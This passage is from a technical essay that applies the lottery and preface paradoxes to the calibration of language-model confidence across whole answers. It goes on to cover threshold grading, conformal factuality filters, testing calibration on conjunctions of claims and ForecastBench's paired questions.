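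- The probability that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.951, so rule 1 requires the author to accept that as well.
- By rule 2, the author must accept that all the claims are true and that one of them is false. Rule 3 forbids this.

The lottery statements cannot all be true, because one ticket is known to win. The claims in the book can all be true, since they conflict only with the author's estimate of how often such claims are wrong.

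Most long answers from language models resemble the book in the preface paradox. The lottery paradox arises when someone asks about rival answers one at a time. Suppose exactly one of 20 people wrote an anonymous letter, and the evidence doesn't favour any of them. A model that asserts any claim with a probability of at least 0.95 can say of each person, in 20 separate conversations, that they did not write it. Nineteen of these replies will be correct, but together they imply that none of the 20 wrote the letter.

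### Giving up the conjunction rule

Kyburg himself rejects rule 2. If asked whether a particular ticket will win, he would simply answer "no". If asked whether it is true that neither of two tickets will win, he would say that he doesn't know and give the probability.

The accepted statements can then be inconsistent, but only in what Kyburg calls a weak sense, meaning that no single statement contradicts itself although they cannot all be true together. Anything that follows from one accepted statement is at least as probable as that statement, so it can be accepted too. A conclusion that needs several accepted statements must meet the threshold itself, and by Adams's result its probability is at least one minus the sum of their uncertainties.

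Kyburg argues that weak inconsistency is common and often harmless. Scientists can be sure that any one of a thousand measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that at least one of the thousand is not. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least one measurement falls outside that range is about 93%. Nobody can say which measurement to reject, and rejecting all of them would be absurd.

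Under a probability threshold, accepting A and accepting B separately doesn't justify relying on both together. Each combination needs its own check. Someone who has the probabilities can manage this, but the reader of a model's answer usually doesn't have them. Readers take a paragraph of ten plain statements as a commitment to all ten, even if the model applied the threshold to each separately.

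### Restricting which claims are acceptable

Other philosophers keep rule 2 and make rule 1 stricter. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a probable statement only if it is more probable than every statement that competes with it. In a fair lottery, this rule stops us from accepting that any particular ticket will lose, because all the tickets have the same chance. But Kyburg points out that if the chances differ slightly, someone following the rule can accept that the least likely ticket will lose, set it aside, do the same with the next, and continue until one ticket remains. They end up accepting that this ticket will win, although its chance may be barely more than one in a hundred.

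John Pollock treated the lottery and preface paradoxes differently. In a fair lottery, each ticket that loses makes the others more likely to win, so statements that a given ticket will lose count against one another, and Pollock accepted none of them. Claims in a book usually do not undermine one another in this way. Kyburg objects, citing work by Goodwin and Neufeld, that many state and provincial lotteries produce the paradox with independent tickets. If ten million players each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of winning, one player's loss does not change the others' chances, but the probability that somebody wins is still about 0.99995. The lottery paradox therefore does not require the claims to be dependent.

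Another approach is to consider statements one at a time and accept each probable one unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the raffle, this means accepting that the first 99 tickets considered will lose, and therefore that the last will win, so the order alone determines which ticket is accepted as the winner. Choh Man Teng's version recalculates each probability on the assumption that everything accepted so far is true. With 100 tickets and a threshold of 0.95, it accepts that 81 tickets will lose and then stops, because the next ticket would have a one-in-19 chance of winning. The accepted statements are consistent, but the probability that all 81 are true is only 0.19. Similarly, a model that checks each new sentence on the assumption that its earlier sentences are correct can produce a consistent passage that is unlikely to be entirely true.

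Hannes Leitgeb requires beliefs to be stable, meaning that a belief must remain more probable than not if one learns anything compatible with what one already believes. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test, because someone who learned that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 had won would give it a probability of only 0.5. Stable beliefs obey rules 2 and 3, and the conjunction of everything one believes is more probable than not. They obey rule 1 only if the threshold can change with the situation. In the raffle, it would have to be above 0.99.

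What is stable also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the only possibilities considered are that ticket 1 wins and that it loses, "ticket 1 will lose" is stable after all. Fine divisions leave very little to believe. If an answer contains 30 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, and one distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, the only uncertain statement that is stable is that at least one claim is true.

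Martin Smith replaces high probability with what he calls *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. A winning ticket needs no special explanation, so nobody should accept that a given ticket will lose. If a newspaper reports the wrong result, that does need an explanation, such as a misprint or fraud. Normic support carries over from claims to their conjunction, so Smith can keep rule 2. A drawback is that the book's author may accept that all 300 claims are true, although the probability of this is only 0.049.

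It is also unclear when a language model's mistake needs a special explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a model's probabilities are calibrated after its initial training, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training examples that concern a fact seen only once. A wrong birthday for an obscure person is then much like a winning lottery ticket, since the model was going to get somebody's birthday wrong.

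Timothy Williamson and others hold that one should assert only what one knows. Before the draw, nobody knows that a given ticket will lose, however large the lottery, so under this rule nobody should assert it, and the paradox does not arise. But a tester cannot tell from a model's confidence alone whether the model meets this standard, because knowledge requires truth as well as good grounds, and two claims with the same probability can differ in whether anyone knows them.

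These proposals explain some ordinary judgments better than a threshold does, but most need information that a confidence score does not contain. A tester who has only probabilities can apply a threshold, provided it is clear what the threshold applies to.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst, in papers from 2016 and 2019, defend rule 1 by expected accuracy. Suppose that accepting a true statement gains R points, accepting a false one loses W points, and accepting neither the statement nor its negation scores 0. A statement with probability p then has an expected score of

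p × R − (1 − p) × W

Accepting a statement with probability p has a positive expected score when p is greater than W/(R + W), where R is the gain if the statement is true and W is the loss if it is false. Someone who accepts exactly the statements above this level maximises the expected total score. The conjunction of two accepted statements has its own gain and loss, and its probability may fall below the level, so rule 2, which requires accepting the conjunction too, fails. This argument depends on adding up the scores of separate statements, so it does not apply when one false statement makes all the others worthless.

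The threshold also depends on what is at stake, as Kyburg had noted. If possible losses and gains never differ by more than a factor of three, a probability of 0.75 leads to the same decisions as certainty. If they differ by more, it may lead to different ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes using the same calculation to grade models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. The expected score for answering is

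p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

The first row describes ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines use this grading and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The paper also recommends stating the threshold in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may do best under one penalty and a bold model under another, so the ranking partly reflects which model's level of caution happened to suit the penalty. If the threshold is stated, one model can adapt its answers and do best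 at every threshold.

### Applying a threshold to a whole answer

Suppose a model writes 30 independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The expected number of false claims is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The probability that all 30 are true is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. The probability of exactly one error is about 0.34, and the probability of two or more is about 0.45. If the claims are not independent, the expected number of errors is still 1.5, but the probability that the whole answer is right can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

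If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9. When the grader scores each claim separately, each has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and the expected total is 15 points. But if the grader gives 1 point when everything is right and deducts 9 when anything is wrong, the expected score is 0.21 − 0.79 × 9, or about −6.9. A model that compares each claim's probability with 0.9 will therefore submit an answer it should have withheld. Under whole-answer grading, it must instead compare the probability of the conjunction with t. Two of these claims have a joint probability of 0.9025, which is just above the threshold, but adding a third brings it below.

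If whole-answer grading gives every correct answer 1 point regardless of length, the safest policy is to make only one claim. The grader must therefore also reward completeness, either by giving longer correct answers more points or by listing what an answer has to contain.

Whether a confidence threshold should apply to each claim or to their conjunction depends on how people will use the answer. Someone who looks up one date in a list of 30 cares only about that claim, so a threshold for single claims is appropriate. In a computer program or a dosage calculation, one error can spoil the result, so the threshold should apply to the conjunction. For a 30-claim answer to be entirely right with probability 0.95, each claim needs a probability of about 0.998, or an error rate of about 1 in 600. Assuming independence and summing the uncertainties give nearly the same figure. To show with 95%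 confidence that a model's error rate is below 1 in 600, a tester would need to check about 1,800 claims and find no errors.

### Calibration of single claims in long answers

Before applying either threshold, a tester needs a confidence for each claim in the answer. In *LitCab* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023), one model extracts the claims from a paragraph and then finds the words that express each claim. The confidence in a claim is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gave to those words. Finally, a stronger model checks the claim against passages from Wikipedia. The tester can then draw a reliability diagram for the claims in ordinary prose, but the confidence still reflects doubt about the wording as well as doubt about the facts.

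*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares five other ways of measuring confidence on seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people and answered two larger sets of questions. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search results. For biographies by the three smallest models, the best-calibrated method was a form of sampled confidence, the share of additional answers that supported the claim.

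The method's calibration depended on how it treated answers that did not mention a claim. Counting them as lack of support gave Llama 3 8B a calibration error of 0.10 on biographies. Counting only answers that supported or contradicted the claim raised the error to 0.37. A detail that appears in only one answer is therefore suspect even if no other answer contradicts it.

Combining the same model's ratings of its own claims with the sampled confidence also reduced error. On biographies, the ratings alone had an error of 0.27. A weighted average of the two, with the weights adjusted for how far they disagreed, had an error of 0.04, lower than either alone.

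The paper's main finding is that models look better calibrated on whole answers than on single claims. These are the results for biographies, using the share of supporting answers as confidence:

| Model | Calibration error, claims | Calibration error, answers | Brier score, claims | Brier score, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.190 | 0.038 |
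| Qwen2 7B | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.167 | 0.032 |

"Answer-level" calibration in this paper compares the average confidence of an answer's claims with the share of those claims that are true, not with whether all of them are true. Averaging lets confidences that are too high offset others that are too low, as happens when a tester puts all claims into one bin. The answer-level and claim-level Brier scores are even less comparable, because a forecast of 0.7 gets a perfect score of 0 when the share of true claims is 0.7, but cannot get 0 for a single claim that is either true or false.

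The columns therefore differ partly because of the definitions. The difference is still a useful warning, because a model can have a good answer-level score even when its confidence in individual claims is poorly calibrated. Neither column shows whether a model can identify answers that are entirely correct. If a model's average confidence in 20 independent claims were 0.7, that average could match the share of true claims exactly, but the probability that all 20 were true would be less than one in a thousand.

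More recent evidence on single claims is mixed. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combined sampling with a check of each claim, then adjusted the resulting confidences on held-out data. For GPT-4o on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence in whole responses with one fitted number. But the claim-level method had a worse Brier score, 0.208 against 0.165, because it was less able to separate right from wrong. On three smaller open-weight models, its calibration error was about three to four times that of temperature scaling.

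On questions built around popular misconceptions, the claim-level error for GPT-4o rose to 0.412. Splitting an answer into claims does not help if the model assigns high confidence to the misconception. Cross-examination, in which a second model questions the first and looks for contradictions, reduced the error to 0.112.

The tested models are all older. Newer work has started to build claim-level confidence into training. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims and its confidence in each, so that it can omit the doubtful ones from its final answer.

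### Conformal factuality

*Conformal factuality* is a method for deciding how many doubtful claims to omit. It deletes claims until the rest are all true with a chosen probability. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to guarantee a future error rate without assuming anything about how the model works.

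Let α be the share of answers that may contain a false claim. The procedure is as follows.

1. Collect n questions like those that users will ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and give each claim a score. Mohri and Hashimoto's most successful scoring method generated five more answers and counted how many contained the claim.
3. Have people check whether each claim is true.
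4. Find the safe cutoff for each answer. This is the lowest cutoff such that deleting every claim with a lower score leaves no false claims, and no higher cutoff would leave any either.
5. Sort the n safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
6. For each new answer, delete all claims that score below this cutoff and join the others into a text.

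Suppose there are nine calibration answers, with safe cutoffs of 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and the tester wants 80% of filtered answers to be free of errors. The cutoff's position in this list is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth value, 0.80. If a new answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, the filter removes the last two.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. The new answer also has a safe cutoff, although nobody knows it. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its safe cutoff is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It is therefore among the lowest eight with probability 0.8, and in that case a cutoff of 0.80 removes every false claim. In general,

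P(all retained claims are true) ≥ 1 − α

If no two safe cutoffs are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method does not delete much more than necessary. Stricter targets require more calibration answers. A 95% target requires at least 19, so nine are not enough.

Each safe cutoff reflects how false claims cluster in a real answer, so the method does not assume that errors within an answer are independent. The scores do not have to be calibrated either. The guarantee would hold even if they were random, but the filter would then delete many true claims along with the false ones.

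Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, only 25% to 30% of the biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In one journalist's biography, it deleted the date and place of birth but kept the claims about his career. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

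### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over questions. If questions about famous and obscure people are equally common, a 90% guarantee is compatible with 99% of answers about famous people being free of errors and only 81% of answers about obscure ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) extends the guarantee to hold separately for each group of questions, such as those on one topic. The tester still has to define the groups, and the guarantee is still an average within each group.

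It is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions, but a tester normally has only one. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation.

If users ask different questions from those in the calibration set, the argument about ranks no longer applies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that answer using reference documents. Across three benchmarks, the guarantee did not hold when the distribution of questions changed or the tests included distractors. A tester therefore needs to recalibrate when the use of a model changes.

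An empty answer also counts as correct under the guarantee, since it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues found that filters with strict targets often left nothing useful. If 90% of filtered answers count as error-free but 40% are empty, only 83% of the non-empty answers are error-free (50 out of every 60). Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers, the accuracy of those answers, and whether the retained claims are enough to answer the question.

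Filtering only cuts claims from a finished answer, so it can never add a missing fact. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to avoid gaps by calibrating the probabilities with which the model produces whole answers, favouring those that are more reliable and more useful.

Conformal factuality comes close to restoring rule 2 within one answer, because it applies the threshold to all the retained claims together. But the preface paradox still arises when a user combines several answers. If ten independent answers are each entirely true with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten are is about 0.35.

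### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one by one works for a biography, but in a proof it can remove a claim that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model finds two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets them equal. The original filter deletes the second expression but keeps the step that uses it. Every remaining statement may be true, but the reader can no longer follow the argument.

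Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe the original method as treating claims as independent, meaning that it judges the truth of each claim without considering the claims before it. They do not mean statistical independence, which the guarantee does not need. Their stricter standard, *coherent factuality*, requires each claim to be deducible from the earlier retained claims, the question and accepted background knowledge.

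To meet it, they have a language model draw a graph of which claims rely on which. The filter first deletes claims whose estimated risk of being wrong is too high, then any claim that relies on a deleted one. If step 2 is deleted and step 5 relies on it, step 5 is deleted too, however confident the model is in step 5. The calibration works as before, except that the tester looks for the highest level of risk at which the remaining steps still form a correct argument.

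In one version, a claim's risk score is the average of its own risk and the median risk of all the later claims that rely on it, so doubtful consequences raise the score of a premise.

On competition mathematics problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues achieved 90% coherent factuality while retaining close to 80% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets under this stricter standard. The solutions filtered for coherence were also more useful as a starting point for a second attempt. When the model completed those filtered with a target of 95%, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when it completed solutions from the original filter.

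A filter can keep a correct argument without keeping the final answer. With a target of 90%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same rate as for the original filter. In the other 36%, the filter had typically left a sound but unfinished solution, or the solution had never reached the right answer.

The graphs are a weak point. GPT-4o, which drew them, had difficulty with long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because the facts of a life do not follow from one another in any fixed order. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. The objection applies only in part, because Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that the minimum guarantee holds even with poor graphs, as long as the calibration labels correctly record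 whether each filtered argument is sound. A bad graph then causes the filter to delete too much. But checking every possible filtered argument by hand is laborious, and the easier alternative is to label each step on the assumption that the steps it relies on are true. Those labels depend on the graph, so an error in the graph can make the guarantee unreliable.

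## Measuring calibration on conjunctions

Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 claims a confidence of 0.8, and 1,600 of them are true. A tester then sorts the claims into 1,000 pairs. The model is perfectly calibrated on single claims, but as with the ten-claim answers discussed earlier, the number of pairs in which both claims are true depends on how the 400 false claims are distributed among the pairs.

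| Pattern of errors | Both true | One true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Independent | 640 | 320 | 40 |
| Never together | 600 | 400 | 0 |

A model that assigns 0.8 to each claim and multiplies its confidences will give every pair 0.64. That is right if the errors are independent, 0.16 too low if they always occur together, and 0.04 too high if they never do. To find out which case applies, a tester has to check how often whole conjunctions are true.

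### Running the test

The test needs claims whose truth the tester can establish and the model cannot simply look up. It has five steps.

1. Choose claims with known outcomes, preferably claims the model has made in answers like those it will give in use. If the tester writes the claims and makes half of them false, ten independent claims will all be true only about once in a thousand times, which leaves almost nothing to measure.
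2. Combine the claims into conjunctions of several lengths. Some should take all their claims from one topic and others should mix topics. Leave out combinations in which one claim entails or contradicts another, because logic then settles part of the answer.
3. Ask the model for its confidence in each claim and in each conjunction, using a new conversation every time. A model that can see its earlier answers may just multiply them.
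4. Draw a separate reliability diagram for each length.
5. For each conjunction, compare the model's direct answer with the product of its confidences in the separate claims, and with the smallest of those confidences.

With 600 claims, 20 from each of 30 topics, a tester could use half of each topic's claims for conjunctions within the topic and the other half for conjunctions across topics. If each claim appears in only one conjunction of each length, this gives the following numbers.

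| Claims per conjunction | Within one topic | Across topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |

If conjunctions within a topic are true more often than equally confident conjunctions across topics, errors cluster by topic. In the earlier example of easy and hard topics, ten claims from one topic were all true about 65% of the time, compared with about 60% for ten claims from a random mix. Thirty conjunctions of each kind are too few to detect a difference this small, but they could reveal a larger one, such as one that might arise if the model took all its claims about a topic from one unreliable document.

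Each length needs its own diagram because underconfidence at one length can cancel overconfidence at another, just as the errors on geography and chemistry questions cancelled in an earlier example.

The tester should also measure confidence the same way for single claims and for conjunctions. If the tester uses the probability of the token "true" for single claims but the model's stated confidence for conjunctions, a mismatch may come from the difference in methods. Sampled confidence works for conjunctions if the tester samples whole answers and calculates the share that contain every claim. That share measures how often the claims appear together in the model's answers, which may differ from how often they are true together.

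### Comparing the direct answer with two simpler ones

A hypothetical test set has 100 conjunctions of five claims each. A model gives every claim a confidence of 0.9, and 450 of the 500 claims are true. The 50 false claims fall in only 30 of the conjunctions, so 70 conjunctions are true. When asked about each conjunction directly, the model gives a confidence of 0.85.

| Confidence in each conjunction | Value | Gap | Brier score |
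|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.85 | 0.15 too high | 0.233 |
| Product of the separate confidences | 0.59 | 0.11 too low | 0.222 |
| Smallest separate confidence | 0.90 | 0.20 too high | 0.250 |

The single claims are calibrated, so the product is too low only because the errors occur together. The model's direct answer about the conjunction is higher than the product, but it is too high and has a worse Brier score. A user of this model would get a better estimate by multiplying its confidences in the single claims than by asking about the conjunction.

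If conjunctions are true less often than the product of the confidences predicts, the tester should first check the calibration of the single claims, since slight overconfidence in each one compounds when the confidences are multiplied. Replacing each confidence with the measured accuracy of similar claims and multiplying again will remove that part of the gap. If the product is still too high, the false claims are spread across more conjunctions than they would be if errors were independent.

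A direct answer for a conjunction is incoherent if it exceeds the model's lowest confidence in any single claim, whether or not the claims turn out to be true. If the answer stays close to that lowest confidence however many claims are joined, this suggests that the model judges the conjunction by its weakest claim and ignores how many others there are. To check this, the tester can keep the weakest claim the same and add claims that the model gives a confidence of 0.95 each. If the claims are independent, adding five should lower the answer by almost a quarter.

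### Scoring all four combinations

In joint scoring, the model gives a probability for each of the four combinations of two claims: both are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Asking only whether both are true leaves out how the model divides the remaining probability among the other three combinations.

For example, when asked about each claim separately, a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "the company made a profit in 2023" and 0.70 to "its share price rose in 2023". In another conversation, it assigns the four probabilities below. In fact, the company made a profit but its share price fell.

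| Combination | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, price rose | 0.60 | 0 | 0.3600 |
| Profit, price did not rise | 0.15 | 1 | 0.7225 |
| No profit, price rose | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| No profit, price did not rise | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The joint Brier score is the average of the four squared errors, or 0.279. Some authors add the errors instead of averaging them, which gives a figure four times as large. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the combination that occurred, here −ln(0.15), or about 1.90. Lower is better for both scores. The log score penalises confident mistakes more severely and is infinite if the model gave the combination that occurred a probability of 0.

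Before scoring, the tester should check that the four probabilities add up to 1. This matters most for the log score, because a model that gave every combination a probability of 1 would get a perfect log score of 0, but a very poor joint Brier score of 0.75. If the probabilities don't add up to 1, the tester can divide each one by their sum, but should also report the original sum.

The four answers imply a probability for each single claim. A profit has a probability of 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with the 0.80 that the model gave directly. A rise in the share price also has a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.70. Each differs by 0.05, so the four answers are slightly inconsistent with the model's direct answers. They also imply that the two claims are related, because a price rise has a probability of 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 if the company made a profit and 0.15/0.25 = 0.60 if it did not.

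To see whether the model's estimate of this relationship helps, the tester can score a second forecast that multiplies the direct answers, giving the four combinations probabilities of 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. For this company, the multiplied forecast does better than the model's own four answers, with a Brier score of 0.229. If the price had risen as well, the model's own answers would have done better, with 0.054 against 0.069. The tester has to average the scores over many pairs to tell which forecast is better, and the difference may be small. If the model's four probabilities were exactly right in the long run, their Brier score would average 0.146 and the multiplied forecast's would average 0.149.

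Joint scoring is practical for two or three claims, but ten claims would require 1,024 probabilities.

### Why scores for different lengths are not comparable

A forecaster that always gives the share q of statements that are true as its confidence has a Brier score of q(1 − q). For independent claims that are each true half the time, this score falls quickly as conjunctions get longer.

| Claims per conjunction | Share true | Brier score of the constant forecast |
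|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.030 |

In every row, the forecaster has no information about individual statements. A model whose Brier score falls from 0.20 on single claims to 0.17 on pairs may therefore be worse at telling true statements from false ones on the pairs.

The effect reverses when most claims are true. If 95% of claims are true, the constant forecast scores 0.0475 on single claims. If ten such claims are independent, they are all true about 60% of the time, and the constant forecast for their conjunction scores 0.24.

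The simplest safeguard is to report how much the model improves on the constant forecast:

improvement = 1 − Brier score / (q(1 − q))

A Brier score of 0.15 is a 40% improvement if half of the statements are true, but only 20% if a quarter are.

Joint scores have the same problem, since exactly one of the four combinations occurs. If the model gives each combination a probability of 0.25, its joint Brier score is always 0.1875. More generally, if a calibrated forecaster has an average Brier score of b on single claims and multiplies its confidences for pairs of unrelated claims, its expected joint score is b(1 − b). A score of 0.16 on single claims therefore becomes about 0.13 on pairs, even though the forecaster has no new knowledge.

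Converting the scores to another scale doesn't help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* proposes a Brier Index, which takes the square root of the Brier score, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. A forecaster that always says 50% scores 50 on this index, but one that says 25% for each of the four combinations of outcomes in every pair scores about 57.

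Even a score adjusted for difficulty can change when only the questions change. ForecastBench scores models and people on their predictions of real events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of those scores, reports that the index for a group of expert human forecasters fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts all date from July 2024. The index had been rescaled to a pool of questions that had become harder.

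### Overlapping conjunctions and small samples

A few claims can form many conjunctions, but conjunctions that share a claim are not independent. Twenty claims form 190 different pairs, and one false claim makes 19 of those pairs false. If each claim is independently true with probability 0.8, the share of the 190 pairs in which both claims are true has a standard error of about 0.14. Treating the pairs as independent would wrongly give 0.035. The 190 pairs are about as informative as 11 pairs with no claims in common, which is only slightly better than the ten such pairs that twenty claims can form.

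Two signs of this problem are a confidence interval that narrows as the tester adds conjunctions without adding claims, and a handful of false claims that account for most of the false conjunctions. The tester can avoid overlap by using each claim in only one conjunction of each length. If the conjunctions do overlap, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups of claims at random, with replacement, and redoing the calculation each time. No conjunction should span two groups, and claims that share a topic or source document should be in the same group even if they never appear in the same conjunction.

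Without overlap, the 600 claims in the earlier design yield only 60 conjunctions of ten claims each. If 60% of such conjunctions are true, the observed share has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 percentage points would take about 370 conjunctions, or 3,700 claims, for a single point on the reliability diagram.

Small samples also inflate the binned calibration error, because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance gaps can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 25 questions, five at each of the confidences 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, would have a calibration error of about 0.15 on average. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 25 forecasting questions in each of six categories, and reports calibration errors between 0.09 and 0.26 for GPT-5 without news articles. With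 so few questions, the difference between 0.17 for politics and 0.20 for finance, for example, is too small to interpret.

A tester can see the instability by randomly splitting the conjunctions in half or by moving the bin boundaries. If a bin shows overconfidence in one half and underconfidence in the other, the sample is too small to draw a conclusion about that bin. When there are few conjunctions, it is safer to compare average confidence with the share of conjunctions that are true at each length, and to use the full diagram only for single claims.

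### Selecting the most confident conjunctions

Users often act only on the conjunctions in which a model is most confident. If that confidence is partly noise, the noise will have raised it for many of these conjunctions.

Suppose every claim is independently true with probability 0.8, but the model's confidence is 0.7 for a random half of the claims and 0.9 for the other half. Its average confidence of 0.8 is correct, and so is the average product over all pairs, 0.64. But in a quarter of the pairs, the model's confidence is 0.9 for both claims, so the product is 0.81, although both claims are true in only 64% of these pairs. If the tester selects groups of five claims that all have confidence 0.9, the product is 0.59, but all five claims are true in only 33% of the groups.

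| What the tester examines | Average confidence | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single claims | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Single claims at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| All pairs | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Pairs with both claims at 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Groups of five with all claims at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The overconfidence is real, and it matters to anyone who uses only the top pairs. The claims are independent, and the model is already miscalibrated on the single claims. A tester who looked only at the top pairs might wrongly conclude that the model had misjudged how the claims were related. If the model were calibrated at each level of confidence, choosing pairs with a high product would not create a gap of this kind.

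The effect appears as a difference between the selected conjunctions and all conjunctions of the same length. The tester can also select conjunctions using one set of confidences, then ask the model for its confidences again in different words. If the first confidences were high by chance, the second will tend to be lower.

The same problem arises when a tester examines many models, topics or lengths and reports the most striking result. Dominus compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices for the same questions. Two beat the price by an ordinary significance test, but chance alone would produce about two such results among so many forecasters, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Dominus still reports their individual results because other people had singled them out before the analysis. A tester can protect a result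 about conjunctions in the same way by choosing the lengths, topics and selection rule before looking at any outcomes.

### The paired questions on ForecastBench

The largest test of this kind described here, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested 17 language models on questions about events that had not yet happened, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Half of the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The other half were based on datasets, such as whether the number of protests in a country would rise by a given date.

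Of the 1,000 questions, 500 were standard questions and 500 were "combination questions" that each paired two standard questions from the same source. For each pair, the models had to give probabilities for all four combinations of outcomes, and they also answered the two questions separately. Dataset questions had eight resolution dates, so each dataset pair required 32 probabilities. The published scores cover forecasts for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead.

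Some pairs were closely related. One published example is about temperatures at two French weather stations, where a single warm spell could affect both answers. Karger and colleagues also give the example of a record high for the S&P 500 and a US recession, which they contrast with the less related pair of a record high and a Spanish victory in the World Cup.

For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) answered 200 of the standard questions but did not see the pairs. Karger and colleagues calculated each group's forecast for a pair by multiplying its median forecasts for the two component questions, as if the events were independent. The overall scores below are Brier scores that weight market and dataset questions equally. GPT-4o was the best model once the pairs were included.

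| Forecaster | Standard questions only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Public | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 0.137 | 0.130 |

All three scores improve when the pairs are included because of the base-rate effect: only one of the four combinations in each pair can occur. But the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4o grows from 0.041 to 0.054, and Karger and colleagues describe the pairs as a particular weakness of the models.

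The overall scores also mix standard questions with pairs, and market questions with dataset questions. The dataset questions are a cleaner test, because many market questions had not been resolved and Karger and colleagues scored those against the crowd's latest forecast instead of an outcome. The published scores and forecast counts give approximate scores for the dataset pairs alone, assuming that every forecast counts equally. In the next table, "improvement" is relative to an uninformed forecast of 50% for a standard question or 25% for each combination in a pair.

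| Forecaster | Standard questions: Brier | Improvement | Pairs: Brier | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 53% | 0.082 | 56% |
| Public | 0.153 | 39% | 0.108 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 45% | 0.159 | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.176 | 30% | 0.160 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 36% | 0.179 | 4% |

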